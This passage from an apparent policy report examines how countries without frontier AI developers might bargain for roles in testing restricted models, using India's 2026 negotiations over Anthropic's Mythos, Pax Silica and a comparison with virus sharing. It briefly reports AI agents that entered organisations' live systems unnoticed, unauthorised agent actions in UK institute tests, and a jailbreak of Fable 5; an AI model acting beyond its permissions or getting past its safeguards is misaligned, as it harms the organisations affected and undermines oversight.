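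Current revenue may understate what a developer would lose. Users who pay nothing now may pay later, and a growing company will not want to leave a large country to a competitor. Anthropic may also have different priorities from an ordinary company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' interests against a public benefit and leaves its founders with a slight majority of the votes on most matters. The founders could accept lost sales for security, or give a country access that its revenue would not justify.

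In 2025, about 47% of Anthropic's sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. This gives regulators another way to reach the company, because cloud providers often have local offices and data centres, and far more business to lose in a country than the AI developer does. A government could forbid them to offer a model that nobody had evaluated, but this would bring it into conflict with companies that its own ministries and banks may rely on.

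Small markets could add up to a large one, as the EU's 27 members have shown. A group of states could require one joint evaluation and let any developer that passed it sell in all of them. The developer would have more revenue at stake and only one set of testers to admit. The members could share the cost of training and equipping the testers. But as with virus samples, each member would be tempted to offer easier terms to attract companies.

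### American pressure against digital rules

A state that restricts an American AI product may also face trade pressure from Washington. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the European Commission had fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral.

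Threats like these increase c in the formula. A country that exports clothing or cars to the United States could lose far more from a tariff than it would gain from a place in AI testing. The threats also stem from the home government's wider complaints about digital rules, so a developer willing to cooperate with a foreign tester may not be able to get them withdrawn.

Trade agreements can turn such pressure into obligations. Malaysia's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, signed on 26 October 2025, bars Malaysia from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. It also bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over or give access to source code and other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. Malaysia must allow businesses to move data across borders, with appropriate protections. Indonesia's agreement, signed on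 19 February 2026, contains similar commitments on digital taxes and data transfers.

The Malaysian clause on technology matters most for AI evaluation. Malaysia would almost certainly break the agreement if it demanded a model's weights or source code as a condition of sale. The EU's rules would let the Commission demand either for a model on its market. A test in which officials only send the model questions and read its answers would be easier to defend, because they never hold the technology, though an American company could still argue that using an unreleased model amounts to "access". Asking only for the results of tests that others had run would be easier still to defend.

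Neither agreement takes effect until both sides have completed their domestic procedures. Both countries made their concessions largely to reduce US tariffs, but the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose those tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the incentive for the agreements, but the United States can still threaten tariffs under other laws, which are slower to use and narrower in scope.

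Signing such an agreement also does not seem to stop a government from acting against an obvious harm. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after it signed. The safest rule is probably one that has a clear safety purpose and applies to Chinese, European and American developers alike, although nearly all the models that meet a high threshold for danger may still be American.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

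A country loses less by refusing an American product if its people have an alternative. Open-weight models increasingly provide one, and many of the best are Chinese. With invented values of V = 20 and s = 0.2, the developer stands to lose 16. A country that would lose 30 by going without an American model has no leverage, because its loss is larger than the developer's. If an open-weight model cuts that loss to 6, the concession in the formula rises to 5.

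Good substitutes also reduce what the developer earns there. If local businesses switch to the free model anyway, V might fall from 20 to 12 and the concession to less than 2. A country therefore has the most leverage when it could manage without the American model but its companies would still rather pay for it.

For ordinary office work that may already be realistic. In June 2026, CEPS cited figures that put the best closed model only 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. That comparison is much less useful for judging the abilities that made governments want Mythos, such as finding serious flaws in old software. Some European companies are looking for an alternative there too. Heise online reports that BNP Paribas has expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for powerful cyber models, though Schaefer describes Mistral as far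 behind the American companies.

A state that refuses an American model and switches to a Chinese open-weight model gains no role in evaluating the American one, which others could still use against it. It also gains no role in testing the Chinese model before release, because the developer decides when to publish the weights and whom to consult first.

It may also be adopting a less safe product. CEPS cites findings by the security company Palo Alto Networks that users could easily bypass the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1 model. Market controls do little once a model's weights are public. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but Italians could still download the model from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. CEPS wants the EU to regulate such platforms. Regulation would make dangerous models harder to find, but copies would still circulate elsewhere.

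Open weights allow any government to run its own tests after release, without asking permission and with more complete access than most companies give outsiders. A state could use them to train evaluators and to find out how a model behaves in the country's languages. A track record seems to have helped the UK institute gain access, and a few years of published tests on open-weight models would give another country's institute a record to show developers.

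## Bargaining with minerals, infrastructure and political cooperation

A country with few paying customers for AI may still supply something that developers or the US government need. AI chips contain minerals from many countries and are packaged in factories in Asia, and data centres need land, electricity and investors. The US government also wants other governments' support in negotiations over AI rules. In the bargaining formula, V is now the value to the American side of what the country provides, and s depends mostly on how soon someone else could provide it.

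### What excluded states could refuse

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates.

| What a state could refuse | Main holders outside the United States | How soon others could replace it | Who would have to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | China for refined rare earths and gallium, Congo for cobalt, Indonesia for nickel, Chile for copper | Months from stockpiles, years for a refinery, often a decade or more for a mine | China alone for some metals, otherwise the main miners and refiners |
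| Chip packaging | Taiwan for the most advanced work, Malaysia and the Philippines for much of the rest | Two or three years for a new plant | Taiwan alone for advanced work, most of the region for the rest |
| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf states, Brazil, India, Malaysia, the Nordic countries | At once for a planned site, one to three years for a running one | Nearly every country with spare electricity |
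| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Singapore, Japan | Weeks or months, unless markets fall | All the large state funds, and private investors too |
| Incident reports | Mostly the developers | Quickly for common faults, slowly for local ones | States that share a language or a type of system |
| Support for international rules | Every government | At once, if a smaller group of states will do | Enough states to deny a rule wide acceptance |

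China is the clearest example of a state using minerals to win concessions, although it builds frontier models itself and so is not a typical excluded state. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making machines. Three weeks later China and the United States agreed a truce. China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

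No excluded state has that kind of hold over a mineral that AI depends on. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it stopped exports for almost eight months. Prices rose sharply, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so carmakers would have run short long before any AI developer did. Mining countries also tend to sell to refiners, many of them Chinese, so a refusal to sell would hurt several other parties before it affected AI developers.

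A threat over minerals may also work only once. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, describes this leverage as potentially a "depreciating asset", because buyers look for other suppliers after the first scare. Two months after China announced its controls, the United States and six partners launched Pax Silica, an initiative to make AI supply chains less dependent on unreliable countries. Rich states could not respond to Indonesia in the same way in 2007, because nobody could choose where H5N1 infected people.

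The strongest positions are probably in chip-making. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. So s is very low for the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. But c is high, because their largest companies would lose sales and their governments rely on the United States for defence. Washington also has other reasons to accommodate these countries.

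A country that hosts data centres has the least leverage while it is competing for the investment, because the company can build elsewhere. Its leverage grows once the data centre is running, because the company cannot move it. The government could set a condition in the original permit, such as requiring the operator's partner developers to share evaluation results with the country's regulator. The company might accept if the site offered cheap power during a shortage. But the company could later retaliate by not sending new chips, and old ones lose value fast.

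Withholding incident reports would give excluded states less leverage than it may seem. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, issued a critical alert about AI agents that had got into organisations' live systems. None of those organisations had noticed until the developer told them, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). In these cases the states needed reports from the developers. A health ministry might be the first to see a model giving dangerous advice in its own hospitals, but keeping quiet about it would mainly harm patients there.

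### India's seven months of negotiation

India is the best-documented case of a large excluded state seeking access to a restricted model without the EU's legal powers. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, included no Indian companies. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) describes the alarm that followed. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to strengthen their defences, and the chairman of the State Bank of India led a panel on the risks. Hundreds of millions of Indians depend on the country's digital payment system, and banks have trouble repairing software quickly because they must keep it running.

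The Indian government opened talks with the US government about joining Glasswing. It also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, arguing that banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure should not depend on servers outside Indian jurisdiction. Anthropic gave no assurance that it would. Local hosting would have kept sensitive data in the country, but the company could presumably still have switched the models off.

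In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include some Indian organisations. Sources told the news agency PTI that there were fewer than ten, including government agencies and private companies (Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026)). They received Mythos Preview, the April model. Days later, the American export-control order of 12 June took the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline everywhere. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported that Indians were now proposing a domestic AI fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open models.

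India raised the cut-off with American officials at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in late June. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said he came away with an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

The wording protects access that India already has but leaves Washington free to refuse the next model. It also comes from Krishnan's account of a conversation. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models in an interview carried by Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026). In a longer version of the interview, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he added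 that the discussions were too sensitive to discuss publicly.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 outlasted the summit. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) dates the full lifting of export controls to 30 June. But a week later, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Indians could use Fable 5 again while Mythos 5 remained limited to the original Glasswing participants. On 13 July, Krishnan still called American export restrictions a hurdle. Both accounts could be right if Washington withdrew the formal order but kept an informal say over who received Mythos 5.

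It is also odd that the ministry was asking for access in July if Indian government agencies had received it in June. The most likely explanation is that the June group had the older model and did not include CERT-In, which would do most of the government's testing.

Meanwhile, the ministry prepared a fallback. CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other AI models to look for flaws in Indian software, as a rehearsal for Mythos (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). Gupta quotes Krishnan as rating these models 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), covering the same conference, reports him saying that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. The difference matters because a model could handle most routine checks and still miss the old, well-hidden flaws that governments wanted Mythos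 to find. Neither account explains how the ministry reached its figure.

The fallback made waiting less costly for India, but it did nothing by itself to make Washington need India more.

By August, Indian customers could run Anthropic's models on Amazon's servers in India, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. That meets part of the request for local hosting, though Anthropic had good commercial reasons to do it and there is no sign that it covers Mythos. In early November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos, without specifying which version. They expected to use it slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)).

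On 3 December Anthropic announced a small applied AI lab in India, due to open in early 2027. Its engineers will work with government agencies, research institutions and non-profits on public services, cyber defence and tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026)). The lab builds on existing work with CERT-In, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026). The announced plans do not include evaluating unreleased models.

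India has therefore reached the third rung of the ladder, using a restricted model, Mythos, for its own defence. A few organisations began doing so in June, and the government's cyber agency, CERT-In, followed in November. CERT-In uses Mythos to test Indian software but is not known to have any part in testing the model.

### What India had to bargain with

India does not appear to have threatened to withhold anything during these months, and it had already given its political cooperation before the cut-off in June. In February it joined Pax Silica and announced a separate AI partnership with the United States. NDTV reported that the two governments endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation over heavy-handed oversight and agreed to work together on minerals, energy and chips.

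That support may still have helped, since the summit gave Krishnan a place to complain and Helberg a reason to be polite. But the more convincing source of pressure was the prospect of Indian companies switching to Chinese models. Gupta reported that businesses were considering open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, and that those that switched were unlikely to return soon because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retraining and certification. Even without a threat from a minister, Washington could see that it might lose a large market to China for years if it cut India off.

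In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) responds to this shared worry by proposing that the United States and India distil models together, to give the Global South an alternative to capable Chinese models. Distillation means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. Engineers who helped distil an American model would learn a good deal about its behaviour, so this might bring India closer to a testing role than more places in Glasswing would.

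The EU's cyber agency received Mythos about two months before CERT-In did, so the EU's much stronger legal position may have helped it get access sooner, but it did not secure a higher level of access. One comparison is not conclusive, but both cases are consistent with access depending on when Anthropic and Washington were ready to widen it and whom they trusted with it.

### Pax Silica's members and promises

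Pax Silica is the obvious place to trade supplies for access to AI. Its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth to join (Hudson Institute, 2026), and the EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

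The *Pax Silica Declaration* places no binding duties on members. They support cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models", and agree on the importance of working together to protect sensitive technology. The declaration comes close to linking supplies with access to AI where the signatories state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technologies shaping the AI economy.

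The declaration does not guarantee the best models to a country that helps secure the supply chain, although a generous reading supports that expectation. The word "endeavor" commits nobody to a result, the declaration does not define a trusted partner, and an offer of chips or cloud services could count as access to the stack. The text also does not mention evaluation. Six months after the founders signed it, the United States barred foreigners, including citizens of countries that had joined, from two of the most advanced models. Brookings argued that Washington could hardly export its full range of AI technology while refusing its most advanced models to every foreigner.

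Pax Silica membership does not seem to have decided who received Mythos either. Canada is not a member, but the Financial Times lists it among the countries in the June expansion of Glasswing. Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE are members and are not on the list. One or two of these omissions may be accidental, but Canada's inclusion is hard to explain if access depended on supply-chain cooperation.

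At the June summit, 35 countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support regulation that promotes innovation and plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips. In return, the statement offers wider access to computing power, investment and joint work on models, but it does not promise access to any particular model or give governments a role in testing. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

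This is probably the most valuable thing many signatories had to offer, and they seem to have given it away for little in return. A government that later wants to make developers submit to testing before they sell a product will have to explain how that fits the statement. It could point out that the statement also refers to "secure and trusted" AI, but American negotiators would have an easy reply.

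The practical benefits have been modest so far. The State Department offers members a "concierge" service for buying American AI products (Edwards, 2026, *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*). There are plans for an industrial site in the Philippines for chip packaging and minerals processing, a customs project starting in Panama, and an investment fund involving companies from Japan, Singapore and the UAE. Bean found few concrete results and urged Washington to produce some by the initiative's first anniversary, in December.

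Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer quoted by Gupta, thinks India should use Pax Silica to ask for the treatment that close allies get, or at least a published framework for trusted partners, so that access no longer depends on Washington's discretion. Such a framework could be the link that the declaration lacks. To matter for oversight, it would have to cover evaluation results as well as the use of models.

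### How the UAE traded capital and energy for chips

The United Arab Emirates made a much more explicit bargain. It had money to invest and could supply electricity and land quickly. It wanted advanced American chips, which it could not import without US approval. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership that included plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

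In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE then joined Pax Silica. The UAE Embassy in Washington attributes the authorisation to sustained talks and trust between the two governments, but the investment surely helped.

The bargain had several features that India's lacked. Each side wanted something specific, and officials could count chips and dollars. Because both come in instalments, each side can slow down if the other fails to deliver. India had an oral assurance about models, most of which it did not yet have.

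But the UAE did not gain a role in testing. Getting chips is not a step on the ladder of inclusion, although it could help a country climb it. With enough chips, an Emirati institute could run large open-weight models and build a testing record like the one that seems to have helped Britain. The chips also leave the UAE dependent on Washington, which can refuse licences for the next generation of chips.

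Few excluded states could copy the UAE's offer. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have similar resources, and Norway has the money but not the inclination. A country with cheap power but no capital, such as Paraguay or Ethiopia, would have to let foreign companies own the data centres and would have less to trade. Capital is easy to replace when investors are competing to fund AI, so the site and power may have been the most valuable parts of the UAE's offer.

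### Offers from the states that host developers

In all these cases, the excluded state made the request. Some researchers have proposed that the states hosting frontier developers make the first offer instead, by sharing AI's benefits with countries that cooperate on governance.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI (such as computing power), sharing access to AI systems, and sharing money. Any of these could be offered only to states that join an international safety agreement. The paper's precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

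Offering cooperation gives an excluded state leverage only if frontier states want that cooperation. At present, a country without a frontier developer can help stop chip smuggling and refuse to host reckless companies, which is useful but limited. Its cooperation would become more valuable over time if dangerous models became cheap enough to build almost anywhere, because a single country outside the agreement could then undermine it. The problem would begin to resemble disease surveillance, where everyone's protection depends on the weakest participant.

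Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful state could use benefits to coerce weaker ones, or withdraw them after a country has come to rely on them, leaving it worse off than before. The June cut-off illustrated that danger, although it involved commercial products rather than promised benefits. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes things worse, because a country that is catching up sees a better chance of winning and races harder.

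The United States shares data on the positions of objects in space with other governments, including China's, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. This example fits evaluation particularly well, since a warning about a flaw in widely used software also helps protect the country that gives it from an attack that starts abroad and spreads back home. The comparison is imperfect because the warning could also help an attacker, which is a reason to share it first with a small number of cyber agencies, and perhaps only after a fix exists.

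*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. This combination makes sense because a country is more likely to help restrict a technology if it shares in its earnings.

Belfield's plan is the most demanding. It would create an International AI Agency to promote access and benefit-sharing and to monitor whether countries enforced safety rules on their own developers. An accompanying chip agreement would allow only countries that complied with its safeguards to import the most advanced chips.

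The Nagoya Protocol lets the country that provides a genetic resource set the conditions, whereas in Belfield's plan the countries that control chips set them and others comply in order to buy. An excluded state would gain influence over American models only if the agency also inspected the United States and gave other members a vote or at least a copy of the findings. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. If better algorithms reduced that need, both the incentive to comply and the means of enforcement would weaken.

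### Joint demands and separate deals

No group of excluded governments appears to have jointly demanded a role in pre-deployment testing. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI works on the most similar issues, but its founders are research organisations, such as Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They want the Global South to be represented where countries make AI rules, and they want evaluations to reflect how people there use AI. Besides the multilingual tests already described, their projects cover gender-related harms, tools for clinicians and guidelines for government purchasing.

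Purchasing is the only one of these that offers much bargaining power. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that procurement could help countries shape the market (Digital Watch). Governments could agree to buy only from developers that provided certain test results. But the network cannot make them do so, and it has no minerals, electricity or market of its own to withhold. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and would have to coordinate.

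Governments may also want something other than a role in oversight. According to the Stanford memo, debates about AI in many of these countries focus on dependence, market concentration and assured access, and much less on catastrophic risks. A minister who fears losing access to a model will use bargaining power to keep it, and may consider a role in evaluating the model nonessential. The memo suggests that exchanging frontier access for security commitments looks most viable for countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It found the leverage of other countries unclear.

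The countries with the best bargaining chips therefore have the most tempting alternatives to a coalition. In the memo's "third stack", middle powers would pool their purchasing and rely on open models and varied hardware. According to the memo, Washington would probably respond with bilateral offers, because it could see the project as a threat to national security. Pax Silica makes such offers easy because, as Bean describes it, it is a hub with spokes, in which the United States supplements a common declaration with separate agreements. The health agreements that split African governments over virus samples worked in much the same way.

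Whether a state stays in a coalition depends on how much it trusts the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a joint deal would be worth 12 to each member but fails if anyone leaves. Washington offers one member a private deal worth 5, and that member thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of staying.

| Situation | Chance that all the others stay | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
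|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 39% | 4.6 | 5 |
| Four members | 73% | 8.7 | 5 |
| Ten members, with a private deal worth 3 still available if the coalition fails | 39% | 6.5 | 5 |

In the first case the member leaves, although it would be much better off if everyone stayed. A smaller group holds together more easily, as long as its members control enough of the resource to matter. The last row shows that Washington would prefer to set a deadline for its offer, because a state that can still get something later has less reason to defect now.

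For most of the resources in this section, a small group of states would not have enough leverage. Data centres have too many possible investors and sites. Minerals have few suppliers, but a strong minerals coalition would need China, and American officials would be very reluctant to give a group that included China early access to models. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could form a small but powerful group in chip-making, but they depend too heavily on the United States to threaten it over AI testing.

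A coalition might do better if it let its members keep their separate deals. India could keep its access to Mythos and the UAE its chips, while both joined a common request for evaluation results before a model's release. Members would not be competing for these results, because giving a summary to a second cyber agency does not leave less for the first, although each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. They could also agree not to sign any trade or supply agreement that gave up the right to ask for such results. This would require little of each member and would protect the position of the others.

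Pax Silica's own members are one possible group. They already meet, they supply things that Washington has publicly declared important, and they can cite the declaration's language on access. But Britain, and probably Japan, already have early access to models and might prefer to limit how many other countries get it. India, which had the strongest grievance in June, has had less reason to press since November.

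## Where the comparison with virus sharing breaks down

AI evaluation differs from virus sharing in three ways, though some of the differences are smaller than they look. Indonesia brought its complaint to WHO, where countries that supplied viruses could negotiate with the governments of countries that made vaccines. Indonesia asked for vaccine doses, which endanger nobody. And because the next pandemic could start anywhere, the virus-sharing system needed every country to take part.

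### Who can say yes

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government sent it an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

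The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that mostly involved asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. The company replied that this had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who instead said that the company's reckless response to the government's concerns had damaged trust. Either way, the dispute was between Washington and one company, and foreign governments could do little about it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

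Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, the April model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco confirmed they could still use it. ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, was cut off, probably because the order named only the two new models and Anthropic had promised ENISA one of them, Mythos 5.

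American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release it to more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with extra filters against jailbreaks. Foreign organisations still had to wait longer for Mythos 5, as India found in July.

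On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order, and told the government who they were. Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". In early July the administration approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, although the executive order of 2 June disclaims licensing and Congress has passed no law to create it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion while the order was still in force. Both are probably right about the most cyber-capable models, since a developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product in 90 minutes will not treat the next request as optional.

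The administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The executive order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, so foreign governments may not be able to find out what Washington counts as dangerous. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which is the most important question about it for an excluded state. The White House asked developers to hold models back from Britain in September, then reversed its position in October.

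China may be moving in the same direction. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The draft may therefore have little immediate effect on countries that use Chinese open-weight models. But these models are the main alternative to American ones, and the draft would give Beijing more control over future versions.

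The bargaining formula treats the other side as one party, but here the developer and the US government have separate interests. Suppose a country threatens to close its market, which would cost a developer 40, and asks for early access that would add 10 in security risk for the US government. A deal would leave the American side 30 better off. But the developer would avoid the loss while the government took on the risk, so the government has little reason to agree unless the developer can persuade it to care about lost sales. This may be why no excluded state has yet gained a role in testing through market access, even though it looks like the strongest lever against a developer.

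A defender of the comparison could answer that vaccine makers also have home governments, which might ban the export of doses promised to WHO. Indonesia's real opponents in Geneva were also governments, chiefly the United States. On this view, an excluded state simply has to bargain with Washington. A University of Surrey paper on the June episode similarly recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

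The US government does sometimes reverse its decisions. Britain's lobbying preceded the October reversal, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed a letter against the June order within a week. It also argues that controls on frontier AI cannot work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. But a government review and Anthropic's technical fixes seem to have ended the June order, and there is no sign that any ally threatened to withhold anything. The reply is therefore right that home governments matter in both cases, but a vaccine maker's government may interfere in an emergency years after the contract, whereas an AI developer's government can now stop access before it begins.

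### Handing over something dangerous

A dose of flu vaccine protects the person who gets it, and nobody can use it to start a pandemic. A model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers, and testers often receive a version with weaker safeguards than customers do. Developers therefore have a reason, which vaccine makers never had, to refuse an excluded state access.

The danger depends on what the state receives. An intruder who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. But Just Security points out that an adversary may not need the weights, since ordinary access to a model could be enough to get, for example, code for guiding a missile. Letting foreign testers use a model through a secure connection reduces the risk but does not remove it, though the developer can watch what they do and cut them off.

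The danger does not rise steadily with each rung of the ladder of inclusion, as this comparison shows.

| Rung | How it could spread the danger | Nearest equivalent in influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Being told results | A leak could reveal flaws that nobody has fixed | WHO's assessment of a virus |
| Joint tests of released models | Very little, since anyone can already use the model | Laboratories comparing their methods |
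| Using a restricted model for defence | A user, or someone who breaks into an account, could turn it to attack | None that is close |
| Testing before release | Theft, misuse, or an agent getting out during a test | Receiving live virus |
| A say in release | Little beyond what the state must know to decide | A vote on whether to approve a vaccine |

Rich states and developers could therefore grant much of what is on the lower rungs of the ladder with little security risk. The top rung, a vote on releases, is also fairly safe for security, because a state can vote after reading a summary of the tests. The objection to granting that vote is about power. Security is mainly a reason to be careful with the third and fourth rungs.

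Each additional testing body, however careful, adds to the risk of a serious leak or accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each body has an independent 2% chance of one every year. The annual chance of at least one incident is then about 4% with two bodies and about 33% with 20. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the worst risks currently seem to come from the most safety-conscious places, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute, because they hold the dangerous models. The unauthorised actions by agents in the institute's July tests fit that description.

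A good reply to all this is that a model in testing resembles the virus, not the vaccine. H5N1 is dangerous too, and laboratories in WHO's network have handled it for years. But laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in separate incidents in 2003 and 2004, after the outbreak had ended. The usual response to such accidents is to require laboratories to meet safety standards, and countries that meet them can still do the research.

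AI evaluation could work in the same way. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, has drawn up a matrix of kinds of access and their risks, which could help a developer decide what each tester needs. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* also recommends time-limited access, incident reporting and regular reviews. A state without secure facilities could send two or three evaluators to a country with such facilities. Britain and Canada are already exploring staff exchanges between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office. Hosting visiting evaluators would be much safer than adding a new site, although the visitors would see only what their hosts allowed.

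But if the model is like the virus, the bargaining positions are reversed. Indonesia had the virus, and the known danger strengthened its position because other countries needed samples for their own safety. In AI, the developer has the model and the excluded state is asking to see it, so the known danger weakens the state's position.

A state also risks winning access only to a weaker model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Washington may let different countries have different versions of the same American system. A weaker version could still help a bank find flaws in its software, but it would be close to useless for pre-deployment testing because the tester would be examining a model that the rest of the world does not use.

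### Where one good tester is enough

Outsiders needed Indonesia's samples because testing birds in Hong Kong could not show which viruses were circulating in Java. But a model's weights are the same everywhere, so if testers in London find that a model can help make a biological weapon, the finding also holds in Lagos, and a second test there adds little. Such evaluation is close to a best-shot good, where one success is enough for everyone, whereas disease surveillance is closer to a weakest-link good. In the formula, s is therefore close to 1, because a competent institute elsewhere can replace nearly everything an excluded state's testers would contribute.

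A country gains much more leverage by staying out of a weakest-link arrangement, where its absence endangers the others, than by staying out of a best-shot arrangement, where its absence mostly saves them the trouble of working with it.

However, one tester is rarely enough. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours looking for ways around the safeguards. Somebody still found one within days. This suggests that no group of testers finds everything. It is weak evidence that Fable was dangerous, because Anthropic considered the workaround minor and later found that every model it tested could produce the same result.

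Extra testers are most useful when they test different things. Suppose each tester has an independent 60% chance of finding a certain flaw. Two testers then have an 84% chance of finding it between them, and five have a 99% chance, so adding a sixth is hardly worth the security risk. But if the flaw appears only in Hausa and none of the five tries Hausa, they will all miss it, and a sixth tester who speaks Hausa is worth more for finding it than the other five together.

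| Risk | Would a good test in London be enough? | What a local tester could add |
|---|---|---|
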